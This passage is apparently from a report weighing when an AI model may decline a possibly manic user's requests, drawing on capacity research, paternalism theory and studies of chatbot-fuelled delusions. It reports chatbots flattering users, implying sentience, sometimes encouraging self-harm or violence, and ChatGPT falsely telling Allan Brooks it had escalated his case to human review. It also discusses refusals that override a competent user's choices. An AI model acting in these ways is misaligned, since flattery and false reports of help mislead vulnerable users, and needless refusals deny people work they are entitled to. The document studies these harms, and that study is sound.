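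That is very good for psychiatry, and typical of studies in which every rater uses the same method. The median kappa in the five such studies that Okai and colleagues found was 0.81. When researchers compared a clinician's ordinary impression with a structured assessment, the median fell to 0.45, and the clinicians always judged fewer patients to lack capacity. So a good deal of the reliability comes from the method. Ordinary practice may be looser still. *Improving the Quality, Accuracy and Consistency of Capacity Assessments* (Hosein, 2026) describes a project at an English psychiatric hospital that aimed to get 80% of its doctors' assessments to meet all the requirements, so presumably fewer than 80% met them beforehand.

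The Maudsley study also had three psychiatrists and a psychologist judge capacity from typed transcripts of the interviews, without meeting the patients, which is close to an assistant's position. Their average agreement with the interviewer was 0.60. It rose to 0.84 on a second set of transcripts, to which the researchers had added about 200 words on each patient's psychiatric history, reason for admission and risk, though the panel had also had some practice by then. Text can evidently give an assessor much of what they need. But these transcripts, unlike Owen's nine days of messages, came from an interview that a trained person had designed to test capacity.

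When the panel discussed the split cases, they found they had mostly disagreed about how much inconsistency to allow. Some thought a few sensible answers or a glimpse of insight showed that the person had the ability. Others thought any more than a trivial contradiction showed that the person lacked it. The Act does not settle this, and an assistant would need a policy on it because people often contradict themselves over nine days of chat.

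Assessors who agree with one another can still be wrong, because they may share a bias. Owen and colleagues judged that 34 of 40 Black African patients lacked capacity, compared with 45 of 106 White European patients. Differences in diagnosis, self-harm and drug use explained much of the gap. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but it was large enough that the researchers could not rule out an effect of culture or language in the interview, or of the test itself.

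### How closely does insight track capacity?

In psychosis, insight and capacity are closely linked. Owen and colleagues scored insight from 0 to 28, and patients without capacity averaged 9.8 while those with capacity averaged 23.2. A randomly chosen psychotic patient with capacity has a higher insight score than a randomly chosen one without it about 92% of the time. Performance on a reasoning puzzle did not separate the two groups. The meta-review reports the same pattern from a 2011 review of seven studies, in which psychotic patients with poor insight were very likely to lack capacity and those with adequate insight generally had it.

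For bipolar disorder the corresponding figure is 99%, but this is weak evidence about people in Owen's position. Only six of the bipolar patients had capacity, and five of those were depressed, so the comparison is largely between manic people and depressed people and cannot show which manic people are able to decide.

The link between insight and capacity is weaker outside psychosis. The figure there is 86%, and a substantial number of patients with good insight lack capacity. Owen and colleagues describe a depressed woman who correctly said that her low mood came from depression, and who scored full marks for insight on that question. But she experienced the depression as guilt and punishment, and treating it made no sense to her.

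Here too, insight may only mean agreeing with the doctor, since the appreciation questions cover whether patients accept the diagnosis, and the same researcher assessed both insight and capacity. But if so, we would expect the part of the insight scale that measures compliance with treatment to predict capacity best. It predicted capacity slightly less well than the part that measures whether patients can recognise their strange experiences as abnormal, although the difference was not statistically significant.

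The more important finding for Owen is that insight matters much more for some decisions than for others. In *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018) asked 84 inpatients with schizophrenia and related psychoses to make one decision about their own admission and treatment, and another about whether to give blood or saliva and medical data to a research bank, which would do nothing for their health. For the treatment decision, 31% had capacity, compared with 51% for the research decision. Eighteen patients could decide about the research but not their treatment, and three could decide about their treatment but not the research. Lack of insight was by far the strongest predictor of being unable to decide about treatment, while disordered thinking and poor short-term memory mattered most for the research decision. All four patients with delusional disorder,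 in which a person may think quite clearly outside the delusion, could decide about the research but not about treatment.

English judges do not treat insight as the test either. The word does not appear in the Act, and Gurbai, Fitton and Martin (2020) found in *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection* that insight played a role in 53 of 412 published judgments from the court that hears these cases.

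### Should lasting anosognosia count as incompetence?

American states differ on whether patients must accept that they are ill before they can refuse treatment. *Complexities of competency and informed consent* (Labovich, 2025) contrasts two court decisions. In 1994 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a man who could not recognise his schizophrenia was competent to refuse medication, because the statute required only that he understand the treatment's effects, benefits and risks. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld forced medication for a man with severe anosognosia, because it found that he could not weigh a treatment for an illness he did not know he had.

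Labovich, a lawyer, would write the second view into law. Under her model statute, denial of illness counts as evidence of incompetence when it results from anosognosia. To count as anosognosia, the denial must have lasted at least six months and not changed in response to evidence, and the patient must offer absurd alternative explanations. Someone must have documented the lack of insight over those six months, and a doctor must be willing to testify that it is a symptom and not mere denial. The patient may then receive antipsychotic drugs against their will. A doctor and a judge must reassess the patient as soon as insight returns, or after a year if it does not.

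Labovich mainly argues that when the illness produces the refusal, overriding it does not override the patient's free choice. She adds that insight may get worse without treatment, so a refusal today may become permanent. The first argument relies on a direct link from brain disease to the refusal, and the evidence for that link is weaker than she suggests. She also lists several dangers: patients may deny an illness because of its stigma, their lack of insight may be only partial, and courts could confine people for unpopular ideas. The requirement for "absurd" explanations is meant to guard against this last danger, but someone still has to decide which explanations are absurd.

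Even under this proposal, which is about as favourable to intervention as any serious one, Owen would keep his right to refuse, because he has been doing this for only nine days. A manic episode will often end before six months of records exist. An assistant that has known someone for a week cannot assume a conclusion that Labovich would allow only after those six months, a doctor's testimony and a hearing.

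### Does a riskier choice demand more capacity?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the standard for judging someone able to make a decision should rise with the decision's risk. An assessor can mistakenly leave someone to suffer from a choice they could not properly make, or take a choice away from someone who could make it. The standard should be low when the choice is harmless, because the first mistake then matters little, and high when the choice could be fatal and the alternative is safe. MDedge, a medical news site, describes this as a sliding scale.

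So the same patient, on the same afternoon, could have the capacity to accept a life-saving operation but not to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock accepted this, but critics are suspicious because the assessor is usually the person who recommended the operation. They argue that the assessor then sees a refusal as dangerous largely because they disagree with it, and so applies a higher standard, which the patient fails. The Act's rule on unwise decisions would protect patients very little if assessors could raise the standard because a decision seemed unwise. Assessors may do something similar even without following a theory. The Maudsley panel thought they had probably leaned towards finding capacity in patients who agreed to treatment.

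One way to address this is to require the same abilities for every choice, but demand stronger evidence of whether someone has them when more is at stake. The assessor still has to judge the stakes, so their values affect the assessment. But telling a patient that they need to answer more questions is less insulting than telling them that saying no made them incapable.

Owen's requests differ in risk. If he spends another hour on the formula, he loses an hour of sleep. Sending the emails could embarrass him in front of forty strangers, and resigning could leave him without an income. The assistant can treat the loss of his salary as serious without relying on its opinion of earthquake prediction, since Owen would presumably consider it serious too in his usual state of mind.

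### The objection from disability rights

Some critics object to judging people's decision-making capacity at all. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity, the standing to have their decisions count in law, on an equal basis with others. It also requires states to provide the support they need to use it. In its first General Comment, in 2014, the committee that monitors the Convention concluded that states may not remove this standing because of a person's poor decision-making skills. It called on states to replace substituted decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person in their supposed best interests, with supported decision-making. A supporter might explain the options in plain language, help the person communicate, or sit with them while they think. If nobody can find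 out what the person wants even after a real effort, the committee said, others should act on their best interpretation of the person's "will and preferences".

The committee made two complaints about tests of capacity. The first is that people apply them mostly to disabled people. The Act is open to this charge, because someone who decides badly can fail its test only if they have an impairment of the mind or brain. The second is that the tests rely on the assumption that assessors can measure the inner workings of someone's mind. The reliability studies partly answer this, since assessors would be unlikely to agree so well if they were guessing, but the studies don't settle whether anyone should lose a right because of what assessors agree on.

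The best-known reply is that a person's will and preferences can conflict. George Szmukler, a psychiatrist who worked on the Maudsley studies, uses "will" for a person's deeper and more lasting commitments and "preference" for what they say they want at a given moment. A man who has kept the same job for years and suddenly wants to resign may have a preference that goes against his will. A supporter has to decide which to follow, and that looks much like judging capacity. Other psychiatrists have objected that the committee's reading, taken literally, would leave people untreated during an episode and so damage their rights to health and even to life. Many governments have kept their laws on substituted decisions, and the General Comment does not strictly bind them.

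The defenders of support have a stronger case when they argue that support should come before any judgment of incapacity, which is also the Act's position. Support can also change the result of an assessment. Some patients with schizophrenia do as well as healthy volunteers on tests of understanding once an interviewer repeats the information in small pieces. *Assessing Medical Decision-Making Competence Using the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool–Treatment for Schizophrenia* (Hirakawa, 2023) recommends clear language and repetition for the same reason.

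An assistant could do some of this fairly well. It can explain things as many times as Owen needs, and it could help him list the consequences of resigning today and of resigning on Friday. But the Convention also requires that such measures be free of undue influence, and this assistant may have such influence over Owen after nine days as his partner.

### Can Owen decide to keep going?

An assessor would first separate Owen's choices to work for another hour, send the emails, and resign. Owen has also decided not to hear about doctors, which is a choice about what information he receives.

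The relevant information for the first choice is fairly short. He has slept about six hours in three nights, and lost sleep can trigger or worsen a manic episode. He can return to the work at noon. The assistant, which can be wrong, praised the formula before anyone had tested it properly. For the resignation, he also needs to consider his rent, his notice period and whether he could get the job back.

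It is less clear whether he must consider that he may be manic. If he must, the decision resembles the treatment decision in the study by Spencer and colleagues, and people with poor insight will often be unable to make it. If he needn't, it resembles the decision about research, which many very ill people could make. A sensible middle course is to raise the possibility and ask what he thinks of it, without requiring him to agree. A well person could answer, "I can see why you'd think that, but I do this every spring before the conference, and then I sleep for two days."

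The assistant could then go through the abilities. Expressing a choice needs no further inquiry, unless he keeps changing his mind.

The assistant can test Owen's understanding by asking him to explain the risks in his own words, much as a MacCAT-T interviewer does. It cannot test whether he retains them, because they stay on his screen. If he is too annoyed to answer, he has not failed the test. A clinician whose patient doesn't answer can wait, observe, or return later, and the Act puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts the person's capacity.

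Appreciation is much harder to judge. Whether Owen's reasons for dismissing the risk are delusional depends on facts outside the chat, such as how he behaves when he is well, whether he really slept for two hours, and whether the seismologists he mentions ever wrote back. A MacCAT-T interviewer can consult the notes and the treating team, while the assistant has only what Owen tells it. His sister could probably answer the most useful questions quickly.

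Reasoning is the ability that text shows best. The assistant can see whether Owen compares his options and whether his conclusion follows from what he said earlier. But the assistant may have supplied many of those arguments itself over the past nine days, so a fluent case for resigning could just be Owen repeating them. It would do better to ask him about something they have never discussed.

Even if Owen clearly failed one of these, a clinician would still not know the cause. Nine days of little sleep might come from mania, stimulants, steroids, an overactive thyroid or a new baby. Telling these apart takes an examination and sometimes a blood test. Capacity may also return, so a clinician in doubt would ask the same questions again after Owen had slept.

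For these reasons, an assistant can find signs of capacity more easily than it can establish that capacity is absent. If Owen explains that he has four months' savings, dislikes the job and has been meaning to leave since spring, the assistant has a decent reason to think he can decide to resign, however bad the formula is. If he answers that nobody will need money after Thursday, it has a reason to doubt that he can make that particular decision tonight, but little reason to think he can't decide to stay up for another hour.

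## When is it right to interfere with a choice for the chooser's own good?

A clinician's finding that Owen cannot weigh up resigning tonight would not settle what anyone else may do about it. Nor would it settle whether they may do anything if he can weigh it up and is merely being rash. Philosophers usually start with John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force an adult to act, or to stop, only to prevent harm to other people. Gerald Dworkin observes in *Paternalism* that this harm principle contains at least two claims: that harm to others can justify force, and that a person's own good never can.

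Most of what Owen risks tonight is his own. The forty seismologists lose a minute each.

### Mill's bridge

Mill's best-known example is a man who starts across a bridge that others know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a policeman or a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. Mill did not think this really infringed the man's liberty, since liberty means doing what you want and he does not want to fall into the river. But when harm is possible and not certain, Mill says, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others should warn him and let him cross.

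Owen's choice might not harm him, since he may find a better job. The assistant has had nine days to speak, and it has mentioned his sleep and suggested a doctor. If Mill's rule ended there, the assistant would have done all it was entitled to do.

But Mill makes an exception for children, for the delirious, and for anyone in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting properly. That last description could fit Owen at four in the morning or a mathematician close to a proof, and Mill gives no way to tell them apart.

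### Voluntary enough

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A person makes a fully voluntary choice when he knows all the relevant facts and is under no pressure or compulsion. Misinformation, neurotic compulsion, excitement or impetuousness, judgment clouded by drink, and immature or defective reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. Very few choices are fully voluntary by this standard. But Feinberg argues that a barely voluntary choice is as alien to the person as someone else's choice would be, so protecting him from it does not set another person's will above his own.

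Owen does badly on this list whether or not he is manic. He is excited and short of sleep, and the assistant's early praise may have misinformed him about his formula.

Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which allows interfering with a person's choice for their own good only if the choice is not sufficiently voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. He rejected hard paternalism, which also allows interference with informed and voluntary choices. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, in Feinberg's later view, the standard for sufficient voluntariness rises with the size of the possible harm and with how hard it would be to undo. This closely resembles the sliding scale for capacity. Under either one, Owen's decision to resign would have to meet a higher standard than his decision to spend another hour on the formula.

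Even a choice that is clearly not voluntary should be left alone if it is safe. Feinberg's example is a drunk walking home along a safe road. When Owen is manic and wants help tidying a spreadsheet, he is in much the same position, except that he is losing sleep.

When a choice risks harm without aiming at it, Feinberg says we should consider how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to get what he wants, how much it matters to him, and whether he could get it more safely. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the goal matters to him. The assistant has no information about Owen's savings, but it can see that Owen could send the emails at noon and resign on Friday, and that he would probably lose nothing by waiting.

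It is tempting to add that Owen may be appalled next month, and that his later verdict justifies a refusal now. As Arneson explains, a follower of Feinberg cannot argue this way, because voluntariness concerns the quality of the choice at the time. Young people who take up smoking may know that older smokers tend to regret it, and the choice is still theirs. Owen's regret would at most be a sign that something had been wrong with how he decided. (Instructions that he gave beforehand, while well, would be another matter.)

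Arneson thinks that the case against hard paternalism fails. He calls it fanaticism to insist on the right to self-determination even when the interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous. Shafer-Landau, who once found Feinberg convincing, writes in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) that he is now less sure. Declining to draft three lines would be a slight interference that might save Owen's salary, but Arneson's argument applies only when whoever interferes knows that the interference is worthwhile for this particular person. The assistant does not know whether Owen hates the warehouse. It also talks to a great many people, and small obstacles for every competent adult who wants to leave a job add up to a large interference. Soft paternalism is therefore probably the most that an assistant can justify.

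### Pausing to find out

Soft paternalism, as Feinberg describes it, permits two kinds of intervention. One is to prevent self-harming conduct that is substantially nonvoluntary, which this report calls a standing refusal. The other is to intervene temporarily when that is necessary to establish whether the conduct is voluntary, which this report calls a pause. A standing refusal requires knowing that the choice is not voluntary, while a pause requires only serious doubt about whether a dangerous choice is voluntary.

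Feinberg imagines a policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe. The policeman may use force at once, because hardly anyone would choose this voluntarily. But the man can rebut the presumption that his choice is involuntary. A tribunal must consider whether the choice is voluntary, not whether it is wise, and if it finds him calm, competent and free, he may go ahead.

A conversation can give an assistant enough reason to pause before drafting the letter. The assistant can ask Owen what he will live on, whether he wanted to leave a month ago, and what would go wrong if he waited until Friday. The conversation will rarely give it enough reason to refuse permanently, because an assistant can seldom show that a user lacks capacity. Even a wildly delusional answer would only justify declining to write the letter tonight, since capacity can return.

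A pause must also be able to end. If no answer Owen could give would get the letter written, the assistant is refusing him while appearing to ask a question. It should know in advance what answer would be enough, and preferably tell him. Feinberg wanted stricter proof where the presumption against a choice was stronger. Walking out of a warehouse job is far less strange than cutting off a hand, so the doubt is modest and the assistant should accept a modest answer.

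The most useful evidence would be Owen's opinion after a proper sleep, but the assistant can only recommend that he sleep. It could offer to draft the letter at noon, which would be a longer pause, and Owen would know when it ends.

A person's reply to a warning also matters. Feinberg describes a Mr Roe, who asks his doctor for a drug that the doctor says will harm him. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, he is mistaken about a medical fact and would not be doing what he thinks he is doing if he took it. If he says he wants to be harmed, the wish is so odd that others may presume something is wrong until he convinces a panel otherwise. But if he says the pleasure is worth the risk, Feinberg finds the case much harder, because this may be a considered philosophy of life that the state has no right to call sick.

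If Owen is manic, "I've never thought so clearly" is the first kind of reply, a mistake about his own health. But the assistant is guessing that he is manic, whereas Roe's doctor knows what the drug does. If Owen had instead said, "I'm probably going high again, and these are the only weeks when I get anything done," he would have shown insight and accepted the risk. The assistant would then have much less reason to interfere, at least over the formula.

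### Does declining to help count as interfering?

The assistant cannot physically stop Owen, as a bystander might seize someone at the edge of a bridge, and he can write the letter without its help. So perhaps the assistant does not interfere by refusing to help, but only withholds help that Owen has no right to.

The answer depends on what paternalism is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Dworkin proposes three conditions for an act or omission to be paternalistic: it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, it is done without that person's consent, and it is done only because the actor believes it will be good for that person. Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to pin down. Lying to someone clearly meets it, but he is unsure whether a wife meets it by hiding her own sleeping pills from a husband who might use them to kill himself.

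Declining, for Owen's own good, to write his resignation letter meets the consent and motive conditions in Dworkin's definition of paternalism. But it leaves him about as free to resign as before, so it is at most a borderline case.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defines paternalism differently. On her definition, as described in *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018), A is paternalistic towards B when A aims to affect B, or matters within B's legitimate control, and substitutes A's own judgment or agency for B's because A thinks it superior. A can do this by holding back as well as by acting, and without violating any separate right of B's. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a principle for AI models in very similar terms, under which the model should explain the risks and then respect the person's choice.

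In an example from Groll, Fatima's doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing if she goes to loud concerts, and her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she can't get to one. In a second version, she can only get there in Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. He doesn't owe her the use of his car, but many people would still say that he is treating her paternalistically.

The resignation letter is like Rob's car. The assistant may not owe Owen the letter, but whether to leave his job is his decision, and if the assistant refuses because he seems to be deciding badly, it replaces his judgment with its own. His nine days of notes are more like Fatima's own keys. If the assistant ended the conversation in a way that cut him off from them, it would be taking something of his rather than just withholding help.

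On Shiffrin's account, whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. Groll notes that Rob may not be a straightforward paternalist if he mainly wants to avoid being implicated in harm to his friend. It is unclear what would count as a program's motive, but developers can test whether it refuses the same request from a user who has slept well. If the assistant writes that user's resignation letter but not Owen's, its refusal depends on a judgment about Owen. If it won't tell seismologists that an untested formula works, no matter who asks, the refusal doesn't depend on Owen's state and isn't paternalistic.

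Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is wrong, because it implies that the other person can't make good judgments for himself. This account doesn't depend on motive, so it applies fairly well to software. Owen may take a refusal to mean "you aren't fit to run your life", whatever computation produced it.

Shiffrin's account seems a better guide than Dworkin's for an assistant that someone has relied on for nine days. Otherwise the assistant could excuse a great deal of steering by saying it had only declined. Mill allowed people to avoid someone whose conduct they disliked, but he meant for their own good, and the assistant would be keeping away for Owen's. Groll suggests that people in close relationships give each other a loose permission to look after one another. Perhaps Owen once gave the assistant something like it, but he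 has since told it to drop the subject of doctors.

A paternalistic refusal may still be right. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, regards paternalism as a strong but not decisive objection to an act, and thinks the objection's strength depends on how the act affects the other person's will. He compares a woman who encourages a friend's thrift by insisting that the friend not buy her a birthday present with someone who disables the pop-up advertisements on the friend's computer. Refusing the present is milder, presumably because the woman controls only her own part in the exchange. Declining one letter is mild for the same reason, provided the assistant is open about it. On Cholbi's view, reasoning with Owen is not paternalistic at all, because it works through his judgment.

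### Not voluntary, or just unwise?

Begon warns in *Recent Work on Paternalism* that soft paternalism can become a pretext. People who distrust a group, or a type of choice, can assume that the choices they dislike are involuntary and then feel justified in restricting them. Feinberg leaves room for this by letting the strangeness of a choice count as evidence that it isn't voluntary, so someone who thinks that no sane person quits a steady job could treat any such resignation as involuntary.

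The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, which discusses Mill, partly answers this by separating how a person decides from the consequences of the act. The assistant's doubts should come from how Owen is deciding. He has barely slept, he wants everything done before breakfast, and he won't hear one kind of information. The likely harm then determines how much those doubts matter. A developer could check for bias by keeping Owen's state the same and changing the choice. Suppose Owen, just as tired and hurried, wanted to sign a five-year contract with the warehouse. If the assistant helped without hesitation, its real objection would be to his resigning.

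This check won't protect everyone because, as Arneson points out, a person's settled values may include a preference for impulsive decisions over careful ones. For someone like that, a letter dashed off at four in the morning may be in character.

### When the partner is part of the problem

Relational theorists of autonomy reject the picture used so far, in which Owen decides on his own while the assistant watches. They hold that people develop and keep the ability to govern their own lives through their relationships, and that some relationships damage this ability. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) similarly treats vulnerability as arising in a situation rather than as a fixed trait of the user.

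A flattering partner could do this sort of damage. In the chat logs examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's ideas. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which an AI that fully affirmed people's opinions encouraged them to justify themselves, made them less willing to repair their relationships, and raised their trust in the AI. In one of these experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), however, the non-flattering chatbot had instructions to regard the user's conduct as unjustified and morally unacceptable. That experiment therefore compared flattery with firm, if polite, criticism, and doesn't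 show how a neutral chatbot would have affected people.

Flattery may also weaken the influence of people who could disagree with Owen. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering AI were, by the end, nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

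If the relational view is right, the assistant's position differs from that of the passer-by at the bridge, because it has spent days reassuring Owen. When it withdraws its praise and explains why, it removes a distortion it helped to create and leaves Owen freer to judge for himself. According to *Position* (2026), many assistants treat autonomy as following the user's prompt unless a safety rule intervenes. This protects Owen's power to give instructions but overlooks how the replies affect his judgment. Mill saw a related problem in people who profit by encouraging others' bad choices, such as the keepers of gambling-houses. He thought the case for restricting them had considerable force, but would not say whether it was enough. A company that profits from long conversations has a comparable interest.

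The relational argument can easily justify too much interference. Parents, lovers and churches all shape what people want, and if a bad influence were enough to justify overriding a choice, outsiders could override almost any choice. The argument is safer as a guide to the assistant's own conduct. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classifies replies that support a user's own judgment, including suggesting that he test an idea against reality, asking what matters most to him, saying that the decision is his, and declining to be his main source of advice. Owen's assistant could do all of these while continuing to talk to him.

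### Does deference abandon ill people?

Burke and Warburton (2025), in *The four principles of bioethics in cases of Anosognosia*, argue that American medicine's deference to refusals may now cause more harm than good. They describe a severely dehydrated man who rejects water because nobody has "operated upon" it, and a woman who sleeps in the woods in thin clothes and eats from bins. If the woman has Alzheimer's disease, her family can help decide on her care, but if she has schizophrenia, the staff let her go because she isn't dangerous enough to detain. Burke and Warburton do not think her refusal in the second case is really autonomous. Marley (2007), in *Anosognosia and schizophrenia*, likewise draws on an ethics of care to conclude that substantially impaired insight can sometimes justify a degree of coercion.

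Burke and Warburton describe a patient much like Owen. He is 33, has stopped his medication, and has quit his job to spread a revelation from God. He is reluctant to take medicine again, but agrees after a long conversation and much persuasion. Within two weeks the delusions have gone and he is grateful. The case is meant to illustrate a principle, so his gratitude is not evidence that persuasion usually works. It does show that Burke and Warburton think doctors should often keep talking after a patient first refuses.

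This is a strong objection to an assistant that hears "no doctors" and never raises the matter again, but a much weaker argument for ending the conversation. A psychiatrist who overrides a refusal can provide fluids, medicine or a bed. An assistant that ends the conversation provides nothing in its place, and it can abandon Owen, just as one that defers to him can, while he is still awake and still convinced.

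Burke and Warburton also warn against going too far. In 1797, doctors in London admitted James Tilly Matthews to hospital. He believed that a gang was controlling people's minds with an "air loom". He had little insight, but he could feed, clothe and look after himself, and his family wanted him at home. Yet he spent much of the rest of his life in Bethlem Hospital, which Burke and Warburton consider a failure of care. So even they require serious danger as well as a lack of insight before interfering. From what the assistant knows, Owen is closer to Matthews than to the man who won't drink.

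Persuasion can also backfire. *Position* notes that heavy-handed guidance can provoke reactance, the urge to resist pressure, and *Adaptive Capitulation* adds that overly restrictive replies encourage people to work around them. The assistant would do better to repeat its suggestion to see a doctor when it has a new reason, such as a fourth night without sleep, than to add it to every message.

### Refusing to agree and refusing to talk

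The assistant can decide much of what to do tonight without a theory of paternalism. It shouldn't tell Owen that the formula works, because it has no good reason to think so, and it would have none even if he were a well-rested professor of geophysics. Declining to affirm a falsehood is therefore not an override, since it doesn't depend on a judgment about his state, whereas refusing to talk to him because he seems manic does.

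Honesty also rules out deceiving Owen for his own good. Dworkin counts lying as a clear case of interference. If the assistant pretended to agree with Owen to keep him calm, or invented a technical fault so that he would go to bed, it would be more paternalistic than openly declining to help with the letter and explaining why. Burke and Warburton similarly suggest adding transparency and truth-telling to the usual principles of medical ethics. They recommend open dialogue, an approach in which clinicians discuss a patient's situation, including any delusions, with the patient and with family and friends.

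But honesty doesn't justify every refusal. An assistant can fix a spreadsheet without affirming anything about earthquakes, and it could write a truthful announcement that Owen has a formula he would like others to test. The resignation letter contains no falsehood, so an assistant that declines to write it needs a reason that concerns Owen himself. It should tell him that reason and admit that the reason is a doubt about how he is deciding, not a diagnosis.

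## What harm comes from continuing the conversation, and from stopping it?

An honest assistant could decline to praise Owen's formula and still talk with him until sunrise. Whether it should depends partly on how the conversation is affecting him. Researchers have a fairly detailed account of how a long conversation could make a delusion worse, and some evidence for parts of it. They know much less about how stopping the conversation affects a person.

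### How agreement could feed a delusion

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that a user and a chatbot can push each other further into a false belief. Their title borrows the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. In Owen's case the loop would run like this:

1. Owen tells the assistant that his formula predicts earthquakes.
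2. The assistant agrees and adds something of its own, perhaps a physical mechanism that would explain why the formula works.
3. Owen takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider. He grows more confident, and his next message is bolder.
4. That message and the assistant's earlier praise are now part of the history from which the assistant produces its next reply, so further agreement becomes more likely.

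Owen's mistake is in the third step. The assistant's agreement would be good evidence only if the assistant were less likely to agree with a bad formula than with a good one. If it praises most of what people show it, it is just repeating Owen's opinion in better prose. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin calls this "a sort of echo chamber for one" in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

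The fourth step follows from the way a language model predicts each next piece of text from everything in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* points out that the original ChatGPT's window held about 3,000 words, so the start of a conversation dropped out after a handful of exchanges. Some newer models can take in hundreds of times as much, and several also keep memories from one conversation to the next, so Owen's ninth night can begin where his eighth left off.

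Dohnány and colleagues attribute a model's readiness to agree with users to its training, in which people rate its replies and developers adjust it towards the replies those people liked. People tend to like replies that agree with them. Illness may also make a user easier to convince, since people with psychosis often reach confident conclusions from little evidence.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-4o-mini play both user and chatbot in 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. The simulated users started with different degrees of paranoia, and each chatbot had one of six personalities, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. So the loop can occur between two copies of a language model, but this is weak evidence of how a person would react.

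### What can case reports show?

Many of the first cases came from the press. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), Morrin and his colleagues collected 17 from news articles published between April and June 2025. In some, the person began with ordinary practical tasks and ended with a consuming fixation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. CBS News describes two support groups, one for people who have had such experiences and one for their friends and relatives, which together have over 300 members. The people it interviewed said they had lost time, money and relationships.

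Reports like these can show that the suffering is real, what the conversations were about and the rough order of events, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, and will probably send a chatbot more messages whatever it replies. We would therefore see heavy use followed by a hospital admission whether the chatbot caused the episode or the episode caused the heavy use.

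Delusions have long drawn on the technology of the day. A well-known 1919 paper described a patient who believed that an "influencing machine" was connected to the bed by invisible wires. The belief developed even though no such machine existed. An important difference between a chatbot and a radio or an imaginary machine is that the chatbot replies to what the user says.

Nicholls and colleagues note that people rarely reported such delusions during GPT-4o's first year, and that reports surged after updates made the model more flattering. They call this timing suggestive, but growing press attention may also have contributed to the surge.

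### Allan Brooks and a million words

Allan Brooks's case is unusually well documented because he shared his transcripts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through more than a million words of them for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. It told him that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die, urged him to contact the National Security Agency, and encouraged him to build a tractor beam.

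Brooks did have doubts. Nicholls and colleagues cite New York Times reporting that ChatGPT resisted his repeated attempts at a reality check. So he had some of the partial insight that psychiatrists describe, but he took his doubts to a model that was poorly placed to resolve them because it had spent weeks agreeing with him. According to If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, he snapped out of the delusion partly by asking a different model. That model had no such history with him, so its answer is consistent with the proposed loop. But Brooks may have asked it because he was already beginning to recover, and we can't tell from his case which came first.

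When Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools over the conversation afterwards, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. This matters for Owen because the tools assessed the chatbot's conduct. A developer wouldn't need to decide whether a user is ill to notice that an assistant has spent a week telling him he is a genius.

Continuing can also do harm if the assistant falsely says that help is coming. At the end of the story, Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and later that it had marked the case for human review as a "high-severity incident". It can't do either. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A distressed person who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it elsewhere.

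### What nineteen people's chat logs contain

The chat-log study looked for common features in 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own or a relative's account, had suffered psychological harm. The logs came through a survey or the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The researchers read samples, drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviour, and had a Gemini model apply the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context.

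Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and did so at least once in all but one person's logs. The paper puts the share of chatbot messages with flattery or undue agreement at over 70% in one place and over 80% in another. This category is broad enough to include restating what the user has just said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages and good listeners also do.

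The worst moments were rarer. Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages, and one participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. (The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and a third.)

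On a sample of 560 messages, the Gemini model's coding matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.61. Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

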